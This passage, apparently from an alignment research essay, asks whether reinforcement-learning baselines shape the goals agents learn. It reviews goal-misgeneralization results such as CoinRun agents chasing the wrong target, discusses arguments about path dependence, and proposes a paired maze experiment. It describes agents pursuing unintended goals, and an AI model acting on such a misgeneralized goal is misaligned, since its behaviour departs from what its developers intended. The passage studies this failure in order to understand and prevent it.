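A sceptic can accept everything so far and still think that baselines hardly matter for dispositions. The best evidence for this view comes from the goal-misgeneralization experiments. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it in tests, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find it anywhere. Small changes to the data were enough to produce the intended goal without any change to the learning algorithm.

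The choice of baseline may also matter less at the scale of modern training. With 100 episodes per update, the toy CoinRun runs reliably found the better strategy without any baseline. Language models also begin reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge from text, so many of their dispositions may already be in place. Engineers use a critic, a group average or something close to it, rather than the full range of baselines that the theorems cover, and nobody would deliberately choose a baseline of −1 for rewards of 0 and 1. The most dramatic bandit failures therefore come from a choice that people mostly make by accident, by leaving out the baseline when every reward is positive.

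There is also a general argument that the path training takes has little effect on the result. Hubinger distinguishes "low path dependence", where similar training runs converge to essentially the same simple solution, from "high path dependence", where they can end up far apart. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing random initial weights until some fit the data. The two methods produce particular solutions with similar probabilities. If that held for reinforcement learning too, the baseline could hardly matter. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022, while Carlsmith's guess is that the path does matter.

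The Mingard result may not carry over to on-policy agents, which collect their own data, because it concerns networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. Hubinger himself says path dependence is especially common in reinforcement learning, where identical setups can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Knowledge from text does not always protect a model either, because it can leave the model almost certain how to approach a problem, and baselines matter most when a policy is nearly deterministic. If the model tries the better approach once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains it only 1.6% of the time. In the other groups, training can only select among approaches the model already favours.

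### An experiment that would separate the views

The evidence on dispositions and the evidence on baselines come from different experiments. Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured behaviour outside training, but they varied the data or the seed and kept the same kind of critic. Studies that vary the baseline usually measure something other than behaviour outside training. *Variance Reduction for Long-Horizon LLM-RL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares baselines for a language model that uses tools over several turns, and plots the size of the gradient and the score on a mathematics competition. *Breaking Habits* comes closest to combining the two, because it trained REINFORCE on action values and on advantages and then tested the agents in altered environments. Action values and advantages differ by exactly a value baseline, but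 subtracting it generally changes the variance as well, so a difference in behaviour would not show whether the baseline itself or the change in variance was responsible.

The equal-variance comparison that Chung and colleagues made for bandits would separate the two. Computing the minimum-variance baseline for a whole network is hard, but the test needs only a single number. Let g be the sampled gradient from one episode with an ordinary critic as the baseline, and let h be the sum of the scores in that episode. Adding a constant δ to the critic's estimates changes the gradient to g − δh. Its variance is smallest at

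δ* = E[g·h] / E[‖h‖²]

and is equal at δ* + ε and δ* − ε. The researchers could estimate δ* from separate episodes as training proceeds. They would have to use complete returns and plain gradient steps, without clipping or normalised advantages, so that δ neither changes the expected update nor cancels out.

The small mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek would be convenient for this experiment. In one version, colour and shape would always agree during training. In the other, they would disagree in about 2% of the levels, and only one of them would lead to the reward. If baselines matter only through variance, the high and low baselines should produce the same mix of goals in both versions. If a low baseline makes agents commit too early, more agents trained with it than with the high baseline should pursue the wrong feature in the version with disagreements, with little or no difference in the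 version without them. Continuing some runs for ten times as long would show whether the gap closes, as the convergence theorems for the ordinary gradient suggest, or persists.

Each high-baseline run should have a low-baseline partner with the same initial weights and the same sequence of mazes. A third group would repeat the high-baseline runs with the same initial weights and mazes but different random draws of the actions, to show how much the goals vary from sampling alone. After training, every agent would play the same 1,000 unseen levels, and the share of levels in which it goes for each object would measure its goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a share of 80% counts as a full preference. Episode length would show whether the agent is still competent, since trained agents take about 4 steps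 to reach an object and random ones about 96.

The comparison is interesting only if both groups reach the same final reward in training, but dropping every low-reward run could hide the effect by removing the runs where the agent committed to the wrong feature. It would be safer to report the goals learned in all the runs first, and then those learned in the runs that reached the same reward.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Telling a 50% preference from a 60% one with 80% probability takes about 390 unpaired runs per baseline, or roughly 500 hours on one graphics processor for the two main groups. Rare goals take many more runs to study. If an outcome occurs in one of every 500 runs on average, it takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
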